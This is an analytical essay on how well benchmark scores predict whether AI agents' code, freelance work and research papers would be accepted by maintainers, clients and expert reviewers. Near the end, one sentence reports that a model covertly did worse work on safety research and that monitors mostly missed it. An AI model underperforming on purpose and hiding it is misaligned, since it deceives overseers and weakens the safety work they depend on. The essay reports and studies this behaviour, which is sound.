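SWE-Bench Pro is a collection of programming tasks with automatic tests, and 731 of the tasks are public. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions don't mention, so they reject programs that work. Others barely cover the requested feature, so an unfinished program can pass.

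An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. The engineers were also more than twice as likely to say that the main fault was a test that checked too little. AI systems again seem to have had more trouble noticing something missing than something wrong.

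The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of its tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Passing a broken task may mean that the model wrote an unfinished program, or that it met a requirement it hadn't been told about. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

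### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers reject

Even repaired tests would not show whether anyone wants the code. Programmers who want to change a shared program submit a *pull request*, and the program's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Maintainers have to look after the code once it is merged, so they need it to do more than pass the current tests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an early comparison in its *Research Update* (2025). METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real programming tasks, and the model's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. But when METR's staff read 15 of the model's pull requests, they thought none was ready to merge.

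For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known programs reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, an earlier collection of programming tasks. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI system had written the code. It also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before.

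The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those human changes. METR took this as the most that anyone could expect and divided the AI models' merge rates by 0.68. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below. Together, these two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

| | Share of AI attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% |
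| Maintainers would merge | 23% |
| Maintainers would merge, adjusted | 33% |

The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down acceptable AI code as often as they turned down the human changes. It removes nearly a third of the gap, so part of the AI models' apparent failure is due to strictness that human programmers face too. Some of the human changes may have had flaws that the original reviewers missed, and standards may have risen since those reviews.

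Maintainers' fussiness over final details doesn't explain most of the remaining gap. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge. They rated 85% of the human changes as at least 80% ready, so about half of the human changes they rejected needed only a little more work. When METR gave AI changes credit for getting that far, the gap between merge rates and test scores hardly changed.

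The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed its tests: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke another part of the program, or it worked but was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 4 Opus passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of the extra passing solutions for quality alone. GPT-5's code was noticeably lower in quality than the Claude models' code.

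The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may be different now. The study does show that the same code could pass the tests and still not be ready to merge.

### Would a client accept it?

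Much paid work has no automatic tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 240 freelance projects, such as animations, product designs and architectural drawings, which had taken professionals an average of 29 hours each. An AI agent receives the same brief and files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

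Mazeika and colleagues first gave the evaluators a detailed rubric for each project. They found that work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards, especially in design, so they asked for an overall judgement with written reasons instead.

The reported agreement between evaluators was above 94%, but the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly all of them. The doctors who never diagnosed the same patient agreed often for the same reason. If evaluators still agree 94% of the time now that agents succeed more often, that will be much better evidence that their judgments are reliable.

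Agents now succeed far more often than in October 2025, when the best score was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and the newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the update to July, gives 16.1%. The agents' supporting software also improved over this period, so not all of the rise comes from the models.

More lenient judging is unlikely to explain a rise this large, especially since the evaluators compare each result with the same professional's work as before. To check, researchers could mix some of the 2025 agents' work with the new work and see whether today's evaluators still reject it.

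The evaluators, who are not the clients, predict what a reasonable client would accept, so the standard depends less on any one person. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required talking to the client. An agent's success rate on those projects could be quite different, because finding out what the client wants is part of the job.

### When the original authors are the judges

Research is even harder to judge from outside. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public. They gave each team's research question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing time for experiments. The teams knew these questions best, so each reviewed the agent's paper on its own question as it would a conference submission.

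The agents did all the programming without help and suggested ideas much like those of the original teams. But the authors gave the papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented the lack of an effect as a finding. They also used less than half of their budgets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and exceeded the page limit. A second experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

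The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been biased against a different approach. NeurIPS reviewers disagree often enough that one harsh review would not normally prove much. But anybody could confirm some of the complaints, such as those about the page limit and the size of the datasets. To test for bias, Kirgis and colleagues could give other experts the agents' papers alongside human ones without revealing who wrote which.

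The agents had also asked AI reviewers for criticism throughout. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later did. The agents usually responded by adding a caveat and carrying on, so in this case the AI systems were better at finding faults than at repairing them. The rejections are limited evidence of good judgment, since a reviewer that rejects everything will always be right about bad papers, and nobody tested whether these reviewers would accept a good one.

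Someone reviewing an agent's finished work may not realise that the agent could have done better. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

### Defect or preference?

An answer key measures only what somebody put into it, such as whether a bug is gone or a title fits the clues. People deciding whether to accept the work can also consider whether the code is readable, the drawing looks professional or the research question was worth answering. Their decision will also reflect their tastes and their mood that day.

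Some rejections in these studies were for defects, and others were closer to matters of preference. Code that breaks another feature is defective no matter who reviews it, and a better test would have caught it. A complaint that code is verbose is closer to a preference, though it matters if maintainers will have to read the code for years. The authors who reviewed the agents' papers objected that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, which is a defect. They also found the results of limited interest, but another expert might reasonably disagree.

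One way to separate faults in the work from a reviewer's taste is to ask the reviewer for a reason and have somebody else try to confirm it. If the second person can reproduce a bug, the objection doesn't depend on the first reviewer's taste. Where the reason is harder to confirm, a second reviewer could judge the same work without seeing the first verdict. METR had two maintainers for one of its programs but divided the work between them, so its results don't show how often they would have agreed.

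As another test, researchers could give half of the agents the project's conventions and the maintainers' comments on earlier code, then let those agents revise their work. If the maintainers then merged their code as often as human code, unstated requirements would explain most of the gap. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. The research agents give less reason for hope, because they had plenty of written criticism and still couldn't make good use of it.

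The original clients are the people to ask about freelance work. Evaluators could predict whether each client would accept an agent's work before the client looks at it and decides. When a prediction was wrong, the client's reasons would show whether the evaluators had missed a fault or the brief had left out something the client wanted.
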